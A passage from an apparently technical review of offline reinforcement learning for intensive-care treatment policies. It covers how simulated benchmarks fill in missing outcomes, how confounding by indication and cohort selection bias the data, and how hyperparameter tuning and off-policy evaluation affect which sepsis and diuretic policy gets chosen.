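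Wanjari takes the last row as evidence of better decisions, but those Q-values come from the policy's own training, and a model that overestimated the value of its chosen treatments would also produce a positive difference. Higher agreement in the last few steps is also hard to interpret, because it includes patients who died and may partly mean agreement with care that failed. These measurements show that the penalty changed the policy, but they are not evidence that it made treatment safer or more effective. The paper compares the method with CQL only on simulated robots.

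### A benchmark that invents missing outcomes

A simulator built from patient records has the same gaps as the records, even though it can calculate what happens after any treatment. *ICU-Sepsis* models about 17,000 patients from MIMIC-III with 716 states and the usual 25 treatments. It estimates what follows a treatment only if doctors gave it more than 20 times in that state. For every other treatment, it uses the average of the treatments that meet this threshold in the same state.

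Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, found that only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment in a later version of the benchmark, about one in eight, have enough records. Under the averaging rule, a dangerous and untested dose does as well as ordinary care, so the benchmark cannot penalize a policy for recommending it.

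The software also offers a harsher rule under which any unsupported treatment kills the patient. Alif and colleagues show that this rule gives the lowest survival consistent with the recorded part of the benchmark. The averaging rule gives the highest survival if unsupported treatments are no better than the average used in their place. Without that assumption, the upper limit is higher.

| Policy | Survival if unsupported treatments kill | Survival with averaging | Upper limit without the assumption |
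|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| BCQ, restricted to supported treatments | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| CQL | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Choosing treatments at random looks almost as good as the clinicians' care under averaging, but it kills nearly every simulated patient if unsupported treatments are assumed to be fatal. BCQ ranks above CQL under the first rule and below it under the second. Ordinary BCQ still used at least one unsupported treatment in 13% of simulated stays, and the clinician policy did so in 48%. Doctors often make an unusual choice at some point, so a lack of records for a treatment is by itself a poor sign that the treatment is dangerous.

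Alif and colleagues recommend reporting the whole interval for each policy. One policy is certain to be better than another, whatever the missing outcomes are, only if its lowest value exceeds the other's highest. Among pairs in which at least one policy used unsupported treatments, 6.6% met this standard without the assumption and 46.3% with it. The second figure fell to 24.9% when the researchers allowed unsupported treatments a tenth of their largest possible hidden benefit. Most rankings of such policies therefore depend on how the benchmark fills in the missing outcomes.

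The intervals don't account for errors in the recorded part. The researchers checked their method on the sepsis simulator of Oberst and Sontag, where the true outcomes are known. With exact data for the supported treatments, none of the 152,237 comparisons classed as certain was wrong. When they estimated those data from simulated patient records, as they would have to in a real benchmark, 10.6% were wrong.

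### Keeping close to doctors keeps their mistakes

Under either rule for filling the gaps, a policy that uses only supported treatments can score as well on the benchmark as any other policy, so the benchmark can't measure what patients lose if the best treatment is one that doctors rarely gave.

Avoiding rare treatments could rule out the right one. For example, in a state with the untreated low blood pressure that Festor and colleagues counted, doctors might have withheld treatment from 50% of patients and started a moderate dose of norepinephrine in 10%. With a τ of 0.3, BCQ would exclude any option chosen for 15% of patients or fewer, so it would remove the moderate dose but keep the option of no treatment. CQL would also deduct more from the estimated value of the moderate dose than from that of no treatment if μ weights the two equally. A safety cost for untreated low pressure could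 discourage withholding treatment, but it would help little if BCQ had already removed the right dose.

Some methods fall back on the doctors' behaviour only where data are scarce. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to records of 78 children on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Treatments with too few records in a group of similar states keep the probability with which doctors gave them. The remaining probability goes to the well-recorded treatment with the highest Q-value. With a minimum of five records, the rare treatment in the two-treatment example would stay at 1% and the common one at 99%. The method uses counts, so it avoids the weakness of shares, but it also repeats any rare mistake as often as doctors made it.

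Their policy disagreed with doctors 71% less often than an unconstrained one, and its estimated value under fitted Q evaluation (FQE) was higher than that of a policy that only imitated doctors. It also scored 38% higher than the unconstrained policy on a "balance score" that combines estimated value with closeness to doctors' decisions. Agreeing with doctors raises this score even where they were wrong, so it can't show whether the policy disagreed with them where it should have.

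In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) control the trade-off with a single number, N. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes N treatments, and a separate Q-network helps choose among them. With N = 1, the policy is pure imitation, and a larger N gives the Q-network more influence. If the model gives a treatment a 1% probability, that treatment is among eight independent proposals about 8% of the time. This limits how often the policy can recommend a rare treatment, whether the Q-network overrates it or it is a good treatment that doctors neglect.

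## Confounding and unrepresentative patients in the training data

A treatment can appear thousands of times in the records and still have a badly wrong Q-value, because doctors choose who receives it. Sicker patients get more of a drug, and they also die more often whatever their treatment. When the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome, epidemiologists call the resulting error confounding by indication.

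### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Doctors have traditionally reserved corticosteroids for sepsis patients who need high doses of vasopressors. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,051 admissions to intensive care in Amsterdam. Of the patients with septic shock, 39% died in intensive care, compared with 10% of the rest. The invented figures below use similar death rates and assume that doctors give a drug to 80% of patients with shock and 20% of patients without it.

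| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| With shock | 304 of 800 (38%) | 96 of 200 (48%) |
| Without shock | 16 of 200 (8%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 176 of 1,000 (17.6%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both groups, but overall mortality is almost twice as high among patients who receive it. If the reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death, a model that can't tell the groups apart estimates a Q-value of 36 with the drug and 64.8 without it, so it recommends withholding the drug from everyone. When the state includes shock, the Q-values are 24 with the drug and 4 without it for patients in shock, and 84 and 80 for the others, so the model recommends the drug for both groups.

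Confounding is partly a problem of insufficient state features, but a designer can add only what the chart contains. A doctor may start a drug because the patient's skin is mottled, or because the patient looks worse than an hour ago, and not write down the reason.

Bologheanu and colleagues learned a daily steroid policy from 379 inputs, with a reward based on survival in intensive care. The policy recommended withholding steroids on 62% of days in the test data, while doctors withheld them on 52%. The difference was more obvious in patients with septic shock, although guidelines suggest steroids for those who still need vasopressors. The researchers had expected a bias towards withholding, because steroid use is associated with severe illness in the records. The policy could also be right, because steroids can shorten shock but trials have not consistently shown that they save lives, and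 the reward counted only deaths.

The same confounding affects their comparison of outcomes. Among days when the policy withheld steroids, 25.9% belonged to patients who later died if the doctors had also withheld them, and 32.2% if the doctors had given them. That seems to support the policy, but doctors giving steroids to sicker patients would produce the same difference. (The published overall rates, 22.4% where policy and doctors agreed and 28.3% where they didn't, are lower than the rates in either subgroup. An average can't be, so these figures can't all describe the same days.)

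### A harmful drug that looks helpful

Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is, when doctors withhold it from the patients most likely to die. Suppose 1,000 patients share a recorded state, and 100 of them are dying and no longer receive active treatment, including vasopressors. All 100 die. Of the other 900, half get a vasopressor and 22% of them die, while half go without and 20% die. The drug does slight harm, but the untreated group includes the dying patients, so its mortality is 190 of 550, or 35%, compared with 22% in the treated group. A policy learned from these records would recommend the drug to everyone in that state.

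A model can make a similar mistake with fluids. If doctors give less fluid to patients with heart failure, the patients who received large volumes in the records are mostly those who could tolerate them. A model whose state does not identify heart failure may then recommend large volumes for patients who have it.

### Checking whether the groups are comparable

A randomised trial avoids both errors because chance decides who gets the drug, so the treated and untreated groups start out alike. With old records, statisticians try to make the groups alike by weighting the patients. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability that doctors would give a similar patient the same treatment.

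In the table, a treated patient with shock has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a treated patient without shock has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The 800 treated patients with shock then count as 1,000, as do the 200 without. Half of both the weighted treated and weighted untreated groups therefore have shock, which is called covariate balance. Weighted mortality is 23% with the drug and 29% without, which correctly ranks treatment above no treatment.

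With many time steps, the groups are patients who received the same sequence of treatments, and the weight up to step t is

1 / [p(a₀ | s₀) × p(a₁ | s₁) × … × p(aₜ | sₜ)]

where each p is the estimated probability that doctors would choose the recorded treatment. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to sepsis records prepared in the AI Clinician's format. They report that no study of sepsis dosing or of when to take patients off a ventilator in this field had used such a check.

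They first trained boosted decision trees to predict the doctors' doses. On the test data, the chosen model scored 0.48 for the 25 treatments on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. For each pair of treatment sequences, they then divided the difference in a weighted measurement by its standard error. Following earlier work, they considered the groups balanced if the average was below 0.25. They also checked whether weighting made the groups more similar.

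The average was above 0.25 throughout. Weighting improved balance for only the first two steps in the test data, or eight hours of a record that can last three days, and for the first three in the training data. When Spear and colleagues considered only the five fluid levels, the improvement lasted four steps in the test data. With all 25 treatments, limiting records to eight steps extended the improvement from two steps to three, but other limits made no difference.

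A shortage of patients would explain this pattern. With 25 treatments to choose from at each step, two steps allow 625 different sequences, as do four steps with five treatments. With 25 treatments, a third step raises the number to 15,625, nearly one for every patient in a typical sepsis cohort. When the researchers cut the training data to the size of the test data, the improvement lasted no longer than it had in the test data.

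Spear and colleagues show that two standard ways of controlling large weights made balance look better without improving it. The first is to cap the weights. If doctors had a 20% probability of choosing each recorded treatment, a patient's weight is 3,125 after five steps and about 390,000 after eight. A cap of 1,000 would give all such patients the same weight, which is equivalent to not weighting them. The second is to divide by the total weight, as WIS does. When only one patient followed a sequence, that patient's weight cancels out.

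Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies carry a high risk of bias, from hidden confounding or a poor model of doctors' choices, or the existing checks can't assess decisions over so many steps. They argue that the studies can't be called statistically robust in either case.

Their results are stronger evidence of inadequate checks than of biased studies. An absolute difference divided by its standard error averages about 0.8 by chance alone, so even a perfect randomised trial would usually fail a threshold of 0.25. Spear and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had set this threshold by experiment for a different denominator.

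The check also requires later measurements to match across treatment sequences, although treatment is supposed to change them. Patients who got norepinephrine at eight o'clock should have higher blood pressure at noon than similar patients who didn't, and correct weights would preserve that difference. The error comes from the derivation, which treats the product of the step-by-step probabilities as the probability of the whole sequence given every state, including states that the treatments had already affected. Comparing only patients with the same earlier treatments would avoid the problem.

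The check is also not a reliable test for hidden confounding, although the paper suggests it is. Weights based on recorded measurements can balance those measurements perfectly while mottled skin, which nobody recorded, remains far more common in the treated group. So a failed check is weak evidence of hidden confounding, and a pass would have been weak evidence against it.

### Who counts as a sepsis patient

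The designer decides which patients enter the data before any weighting. The most common rule is Sepsis-3, which is based on suspected infection and the SOFA score. *Data-driven decision support for individualised cardiovascular resuscitation in sepsis* (Catling, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 73 studies of machine learning for sepsis treatment. Of these, 34 used a definition based on Sepsis-3, 14 used diagnostic codes, and 13 used infection plus signs of inflammation.

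These choices greatly change the size of a cohort. *Optimal Sepsis Patient Treatment using Human-in-the-loop Artificial Intelligence* (Gupta, Lash and Nachimuthu, 2020) used 1,122 patients with a sepsis diagnosis from MIMIC-III. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (Drudi, Mollura and colleagues, 2024) applied the Sepsis-3 criteria to the same database and got 20,496 admissions. According to Catling and colleagues, eight studies that predicted septic shock from MIMIC-III identified between 25 and 4,786 episodes.

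Mortality changes too, as the Amsterdam data show.

| Patients included | Admissions | Died in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| All with sepsis | 3,051 | 23.4% |
| With septic shock | 1,395 | 39.4% |
| Without septic shock | 1,656 | 10.0% |
| Aged 18–39 | 342 | 11.4% |

A broad definition brings in many mild cases, which can dominate training.

The definition can also introduce bias, because starting norepinephrine raises the SOFA score. A patient whose only organ problem is low blood pressure scores below the two points Sepsis-3 requires, but qualifies once a doctor starts the drug. The untreated patients with low pressure who remain in the data all have some other organ problem, so they tend to do worse, which makes norepinephrine look better than it is.

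### Withdrawn treatment, short stays and records that end early

Excluding patients from whom doctors withdrew treatment removes the error in the example of the 100 dying patients, and the AI Clinician's cohort excluded patients in palliative care. Bologheanu and colleagues could not exclude such patients because anonymisation had removed the clinical notes from their database.

Without notes, a designer might use the pattern of treatment to identify and exclude patients whose treatment was withdrawn, for example when a vasopressor stops shortly before death. But that rule would also exclude patients who died because somebody stopped the drug by mistake. The remaining data would contain few deaths after a sudden stop, and the policy could learn that sudden stops are safe, which is one of the hazards Jia and colleagues were trying to prevent.

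Removing short stays causes a similar problem. Bologheanu and colleagues excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours in intensive care, which suits a model with daily steps. Suppose 100 patients receive aggressive fluids, and 10 die on the first day and 10 later. Another 100 receive cautious fluids, and 2 die on the first day and 14 later. Mortality is 20% with aggressive fluids and 16% with cautious ones. Excluding the patients who died on the first day leaves 10 deaths among 90 patients (11%) and 14 among 98 (14%), so the more dangerous regime looks safer.

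Records also end at different times. In the data that Spear and colleagues used, half of the training records had 13 or fewer of a possible 18 steps. Patients leave intensive care because they recover or die, so the late steps come from the minority who have done neither. Other records stop because the study window closes. The patient may still be on norepinephrine and have another week of treatment that isn't recorded, yet the reward for survival or death goes to the last recorded dose.

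### Other hospitals

Of the 26 reinforcement learning studies that Catling and colleagues reviewed, 22 used MIMIC. Only three tested their policy on past records from elsewhere, and only one tested it prospectively. The data in MIMIC-III date from 2001 to 2012, and doctors have since moved towards using more vasopressor. A policy learned from one hospital's records can also depend on local habits. If one hospital starts norepinephrine early and another waits until fluids have failed, patients on the same dose at the same blood pressure are not equally ill at the two hospitals.

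In *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model* (2021), Roggeveen and colleagues developed a policy for fluids and vasopressors on MIMIC and applied it to the Amsterdam database. The policy's estimated value was higher than the doctors' in both databases, even though the patients and the doctors' practices differed markedly between them. This suggests that the policy was not merely fitted to one hospital's records.

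External validation is less informative about confounding. If doctors in Boston and Amsterdam both give a drug mainly to sicker patients, and the state does not fully capture how sick they are, a policy that withholds the drug will look good in both cities. Agreement between hospitals shows that a pattern in the records repeats, but the same bias may have produced it in both places.

Moving a policy within a hospital can also be hard. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried the AI Clinician on emergency department patients and found that measurements the model needs were often missing. One remedy is to retrain a model on local records. Catling and colleagues describe two studies in which retraining improved predictions of septic shock, but local records have their own confounding,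 so better predictions don't necessarily mean safer treatment.

### Maternal sepsis

Some groups are rare even in a large database. In *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022) examined whether the sepsis model of Jia and colleagues treats patients differently if they have sepsis during or after pregnancy. They rebuilt the model from MIMIC-III and compared its recommendations for 74 such patients with those for 370 controls of the same sex and similar age. Both groups had a mean age of 32.4 and similar initial SOFA scores (6.7 and 6.9).

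Doctors had given slightly more vasopressor to the controls. The model's recommendations differed less between the groups than the doctors' treatments did. Carey and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is safe and fair for maternal sepsis, because they think pregnant patients should get the same treatment unless evidence suggests otherwise. They warn, however, that 74 patients are too few for a strong conclusion. They also trained ten models to see which features mattered most, but the rankings varied so much that they judged the method not useful here.

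With groups of this size, a difference of about 12 percentage points in the share of patients on vasopressors could be due to chance. More importantly, equal treatment is safe only if both groups need the same treatment. A model whose features do not identify pregnancy will tend to give both groups the same recommendations, even if pregnancy changes the right dose.

Average outcomes would not reveal a mistake in such a small group. 74 patients are 0.4% of a cohort of 18,000, so a policy that raised their mortality by 20 percentage points would raise overall mortality by less than 0.1 points.

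### Can rich records solve the problem?

Much of the confounding should disappear if the state includes the measurements that guide dosing and the cohort excludes patients whose treatment doctors withdrew. Intensive care charts are unusually detailed, and they contain the blood pressure, lactate, urine output and similar measurements on which doctors base most dosing decisions. Adding shock to the state completely repaired the first example. But Bologheanu and colleagues still expected bias with 379 inputs, and Catling and colleagues regard policies learned from health records as vulnerable to confounding.

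Randomised trials of a drug provide a check on the benefit estimated from patient records. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of a 2025 study that used reinforcement learning to time the drug vasopressin, notes that earlier trials had not shown a significant mortality benefit. If a large benefit from such a drug appears in patient records, confounding is a plausible explanation, although a trial of one fixed strategy can't rule out a benefit from better timing.

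Where no trial exists, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result. Suppose that, after adjustment for everything in the chart, 25% of treated patients die and 20% of untreated ones, a ratio of 1.25. Suppose also that an unrecorded sign of illness triples the risk of death, and that it is present in a fraction p₁ of treated patients and p₀ of untreated ones. If the drug has no effect, the ratio should be

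(1 + 2p₁) / (1 + 2p₀)

With p₁ = 40% and p₀ = 22%, this is 1.25, so the hidden sign would account for the whole difference. An intensive care doctor can judge whether such an imbalance is plausible. If it is, the records don't justify withholding the drug. The result is more credible if only an implausibly strong factor could explain the difference.

The calculation can't show whether the hidden factor exists, and it covers only the kind of bias the analyst has put into it, so it would miss the effect of removing first-day deaths, for example. It also becomes much less informative over a long series of decisions. If the estimated probability of each recorded treatment could be wrong by a factor of 1.25, a patient's weight in a WIS estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.25¹⁸, or about 55, after 18 steps. A range that wide would rarely show whether a policy is better or worse than the doctors'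 decisions.

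## Hyperparameters and the choice of the final policy

A designer can train dozens of different policies from one set of records by changing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, and then has to choose one. The 2021 safety analysis lists untuned hyperparameters among its five causes of unsafe recommendations. Jia and colleagues had tuned theirs by hand, but their policy still made sudden vasopressor changes in 35% of patients.

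### What each setting does

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | Distant deaths hardly count | Q-values depend on distant outcomes, which are harder to estimate |
| Training length | Outcomes have not reached the Q-values of early decisions | The network fits noise, and overestimated Q-values can spread |
| Network size, or number of clusters | Patients with different needs get the same treatment | Recommendations rest on very few patients |
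| Penalty on rare treatments | Poorly tested treatments look attractive | The policy copies doctors, including their mistakes |
| Exclusion threshold | Nearly every treatment is available | Only the doctors' usual treatment is left |

The effect of the discount factor, γ, is the simplest to calculate. A death that scores −100 and lies 20 steps away counts as 0.99²⁰ × −100 = −81.8 with γ = 0.99, but only −12.2 with γ = 0.9. Suppose a dose lowers lactate now, earning 1 point of intermediate reward, but raises the risk of death 20 steps later by 5 percentage points. With a final reward of +15 or −15, the extra risk lowers the expected final reward by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points before discounting. After discounting, the loss is 1.23 points with γ = 0.99, so the policy does not recommend the dose, but only 0.18 points with γ = 0.9, so it does.

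The effect of γ also depends on the length of the time step. Sun and Tang trained all their sepsis policies with γ = 0.99 per step, whether a step lasted one hour or eight. Survival at the end of an 80-hour record was therefore worth about 45 points out of 100 with hourly steps and about 90 with 8-hour steps. They evaluated every policy without discounting, so some of the differences between their policies may come from the discount factor rather than the time step.

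The length of training determines how far back in a patient's record an outcome can affect Q-values. Fitted Q-iteration, a version of Q-learning that updates all the Q-values in one pass through the data, carries a reward back one step per pass. After four passes, a death at step 20 has lowered Q-values only as far back as step 17.

The exclusion threshold can remove a treatment. Rhee tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) on the stroke records. A drug that doctors gave a fifth as often as their usual choice is available at 0.1 but excluded at 0.3 and 0.5. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), a study of patients on mechanical heart support, reports that performance depended on a similar threshold and on the reward settings.

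The random seed sets a network's starting weights and usually the order in which training uses the records. No seed is more correct than another, so if changing the seed changes the recommended dose, the data and the other settings have not determined that dose.

### Different doses from the same patients

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tested how much such choices change a sepsis policy. They used 7,956 patients from MIMIC-III and a deep Q-network much like the one Raghu and colleagues built. Their baseline had 1-hour steps, a recurrent encoder to summarise the patient's history, and a reward for lowering the predicted risk of death within 30 days. They changed one part of this design at a time, trained each version from five random starts, and compared how often the policies recommended each of the 25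 treatments.

Policies trained with different random seeds recommended noticeably different amounts of vasopressor, although their estimated values were similar. The estimates therefore gave no good reason to prefer one policy over another. For each of the other comparisons, Lu and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping the policy with the highest estimated value, in this case out of five. But when policies are this close, which one ranks highest may be due to chance.

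Changing the encoder also changed the treatment. When the researchers replaced one standard recurrent network (an LSTM) with another (a GRU), the new policy gave fluids much more often. They had no medical or statistical reason to think the GRU was better or worse. The encoder also altered the effect of other settings. Moving from 1-hour to 4-hour steps led to more high vasopressor doses with the LSTM and more high fluid doses with the GRU. A designer who tunes one setting at a time can miss such interactions.

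Some of the recommendations looked harmful. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors. Doctors commonly gave the sickest patients the maximum dose of both drugs, but the policies rarely did. Both encoders produced the excess vasopressor use in mild cases, so choosing the better encoder would not have removed it. Lu and colleagues suspect confounding or a poor representation of severity.

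The most extreme policy, which gave vasopressors at every time point, came from leaving past treatment out of the state, a fault in the features rather than the tuning. The study is good evidence that arbitrary choices affect dosing, but its overall treatment frequencies can't show which doses were wrong for which patients.

### Why tuning is harder than in prediction

Patient records show who died, so a team can tune a model that predicts death by checking its predictions on held-out patients. The records provide no such check for a treatment policy, because they show only what followed the doctors' own choices.

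The training loss on held-out patients is a poor basis for choosing a policy. Suppose a network gives every treatment in every state a Q-value of 50, and the only reward comes at the end. Without discounting, the target is also 50 at every step except the last, so the error at those earlier steps is zero. The loss looks excellent even though the Q-values don't show which treatment is better.

The network's own Q-values are no better, because training tends to inflate them. Rhee found that the Q-values from about 450 training runs gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).

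Researchers therefore rank the candidates by off-policy evaluation, but choosing the highest estimate favours policies that the evaluation overrates. Suppose a team compares 96 policies. Half stay close to what doctors do, with a true survival rate of 85% and a standard error of 1 point in their estimates. The other half recommend unusual treatments, with a true survival rate of 82% and a standard error of 4 points because few recorded patients match them. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will average about 87% in the first group and 91% in the second. The team will usually choose an unusual policy, although its true survival rate is 3 points lower. Real candidates are evaluated on the same validation patients, so their errors are partly correlated and the effect is smaller, but it still grows as the team compares more policies.

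Some errors are systematic. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that a policy of never treating critically ill patients can score well, as one did in the comparison by Gottesman and colleagues. A search that includes such a policy may well choose it.

The ranking also depends on the evaluation method. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data from MIMIC-III, in which the algorithms' performance varied greatly with the evaluation method and the reward. In some cases a random policy scored higher than the learned ones. On the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, ordinary BCQ ranks third among 19 policies under the default rule for missing outcomes, but the intervals calculated by Alif and colleagues do not establish with certainty that it is better than any of the other 18.

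### Ranking 96 candidates in a simulator

Tang and Wiens measured how well different scores identify good policies. They needed to know each policy's true value, so they used Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, which has eight treatments. They generated ten pairs of datasets, each with 10,000 simulated patients for training and 10,000 for validation. They trained 96 networks on each training set, one for every combination of one or two layers, four layer widths, two learning rates and six training lengths.

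They then ranked the 96 policies by each score and compared each ranking with the true one using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Score | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling (WIS) | 0.74 |
| Simulating patients with a model learned from the data | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust (WIS combined with FQE) | 0.64 |
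| Q-values from training, or training error | below 0.3 |

If the validation error that Jia and colleagues minimised was of the kind in the last row, their tuning was unlikely to find the best policy. Selecting policies by the doubly robust score also worked less well than using either of its parts, and sometimes led to a policy more than 0.5 below the best on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring discounting, that means survival was over 25 percentage points lower.

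FQE is slow because it needs a new series of models for every candidate, while WIS can reuse one model of the doctors' choices. Tang and Wiens therefore recommend two stages:

1. Score every candidate with WIS and keep the best, for example 24 of the 96.
2. Score those 24 with FQE and choose the highest.

This takes about a quarter of the computation needed to run FQE on all 96 candidates, and it chose policies as good as or slightly better than those chosen by FQE alone. The two methods make different errors, so a policy that one overrates may score poorly on the other. With only 500 validation patients, the procedure worked less well because WIS discarded good candidates.

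WIS has its own setting, the amount of softening. The AI Clinician's 1% is a common rule of thumb, but 10% gave the best selection in this simulator.

These results probably overstate how well all the methods work. The simulated doctors chose treatments at random, so the data covered every treatment well, which hospital records never do. Selection became slightly worse when the researchers switched to validation data from near-optimal doctors. The candidates also included networks trained for only one pass over the data, which are probably easy to tell from good ones, whereas a hospital would be choosing among policies that all look reasonable.

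### Repeated splits

In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) showed that with small datasets, the choice of policy depends heavily on which patients fall into the training and validation sets. They proved that in some problems, using a single split carries a substantial chance of selecting a poor algorithm, regardless of how the candidates perform on average, while averaging over enough splits selects the best one.

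Their method, Split-Select-Retrain, randomly divides the data in half several times. For each split, it trains every combination of algorithm and settings on one half and scores it on the other. It then averages each combination's scores over the splits and retrains the best one on all the data. The researchers tested the method on the same sepsis simulator, with up to 540 combinations and WIS as the score. The table gives the true return of the chosen policy. In the version with 1,000 patients, the policy had only partial information about the patient's condition.

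| Method of selection | 200 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Five random splits | −7.85 | 6.75 |
| Two random splits | −13.01 | 2.40 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | −20.32 | −1.92 |
| Tournament between FQE models | −19.32 | −1.92 |
| Optimal policy | −1.94 | 7.86 |

Five-fold cross-validation did badly because it scores each policy on only a fifth of the patients, which is too few for WIS. FQE's poor result seems to contradict Tang and Wiens, but they had 10,000 validation patients. Nie and colleagues blame the result on the small dataset and a model that did not suit the problem, so FQE's advantage may not carry over to a small hospital cohort. With 5,000 patients, the number of splits mattered much less.

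Retraining creates a new safety problem because the method selects only the settings, and nobody has scored the retrained policy. Lu and colleagues found that changing the random seed alone can change vasopressor dosing, so a team would have to check the final policy separately for hazards, on patients kept out of the whole process.

Researchers also have to choose the evaluation method, and they are still working on how to do so, as in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

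### Selecting on both value and effective sample size

Choosing a policy by WIS alone tends to favor policies whose estimates rest on few recorded patients. In the sepsis study by Sun and Tang, the WIS estimate of survival was close to 100% for candidates with a very small effective sample size (ESS) and fell as the ESS rose. They therefore discarded any candidate that another one beat on both measures, set a minimum ESS, and then chose the candidate above that minimum with the highest WIS estimate.

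The minimum largely decides which policy wins. Suppose three candidates remain:

| Candidate | WIS | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 20 |
| B | 96 | 60 |
| C | 94.5 | 150 |

The team chooses A with no minimum, B with a minimum of 50, and C with a minimum of 100. No formula determines how much uncertainty is acceptable in exchange for 1.5 points of estimated survival, so whoever sets the minimum makes that judgement, perhaps after seeing the candidates.

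Sun and Tang set their cut-offs by hand at 40, 60, 145 and 275 patients for data with 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-hour steps, and used different values for their second training method. They acknowledge that setting them by hand may have introduced human bias. Their validation set held about 2,750 stays, so the four cut-offs listed here range from 1.5% to 10% of it.

A policy can also pass the cut-off for effective sample size (ESS) on the validation data by luck. Of the 16 policies selected with each training method, two from the first method and nine from the second fell below their minimum ESS on the test data. One of these policies had needed an ESS of at least 70 on the validation data, but its ESS on the test data was 2.2, with an estimated survival of 96.9%. The search also included five random seeds for each setting, which made it more likely to select a policy that had done well by luck.

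A policy with a high effective sample size (ESS) can still be unsafe. ESS is highest when the policy treats patients much as the doctors did, so a strict minimum ESS removes unusual policies but keeps those that repeat the doctors' common mistakes.

### A full pipeline for loop diuretics

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combined most of these ideas. Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, which helps patients who are breathless because of fluid in the lungs. The study used 36,570 stays at one Michigan hospital in which the patient needed oxygen on the first day. The policy decided once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give a diuretic, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. The researchers developed the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805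 stays from 2019.

They tuned the definition of the state along with the other hyperparameters. For each of ten random splits, they trained a network to condense 243 features and clustered the results into 20 to 160 states. They then trained policies using batch-constrained Q-learning with a penalty on uncertain treatments, averaged the weighted importance sampling estimates over the ten splits, and required an effective sample size of at least 10% of the validation set. They selected settings with 60 states and retrained on all the development data to produce the final policy.

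They also tuned a threshold for "unimportant" states, in which neither choice makes much difference to the estimated outcome. The policy left the decision to the doctor in these states, which made up 36 of the 60. In another 22, the policy recommended what most doctors already did. It went against the majority in only two states, where it always recommended a diuretic and doctors had given one about a third of the time.

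| Test patients | Mortality, doctors | Estimated mortality, policy | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 stays | 6.2% | 5.7% | 3,168 |
| 2,152 stays that included either of the two states | 3.8% | 2.2% | 550 |

These estimates are much more believable than the AI Clinician's, because the changes are modest and rest on data from hundreds of patients. For the whole test set, the 95% interval runs from a slight rise in mortality to a fall of about one percentage point. For the 2,152 stays, mortality falls by an estimated 1.6 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.8). That is about 34 fewer deaths, compared with about 35 fewer in the whole test set, so nearly all the estimated benefit comes from the two states where the policy overrules most doctors.

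Confounding could explain the result in those two states. The patients were older than average and had signs of mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest made doctors hesitate. If the third of patients who received the drug were those who could best tolerate it, they would have done well anyway, and the policy would recommend it for the rest. The researchers argue that high BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, shows that these patients carried too much fluid, but in one of the two states the average was 406, barely above the 397 of the whole population. The reward counts only deaths, so it would not reflect kidney injury that patients survived.

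The team then removed parts of the pipeline and recorded the worst policy that each reduced version could produce.

| Leaves unimportant states to doctors | Data splits | State definitions tried | Worst estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ten | Several | 5.7% |
| Yes | Ten | One | 6.0% |
| Yes | One | Several | 6.2% |
| Yes | One | One | 7.5% |
| No | Either | Either | No policy reached the minimum ESS |

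Careless selection could therefore produce a policy that looks worse than the doctors instead of one that looks better. The last row shows how much the result depends on leaving decisions to the doctors, which also raises the ESS. Without the 10% minimum, the researchers would have had policies to report in that row, but with estimates based on few patients.

### Does poor tuning make a policy unsafe?

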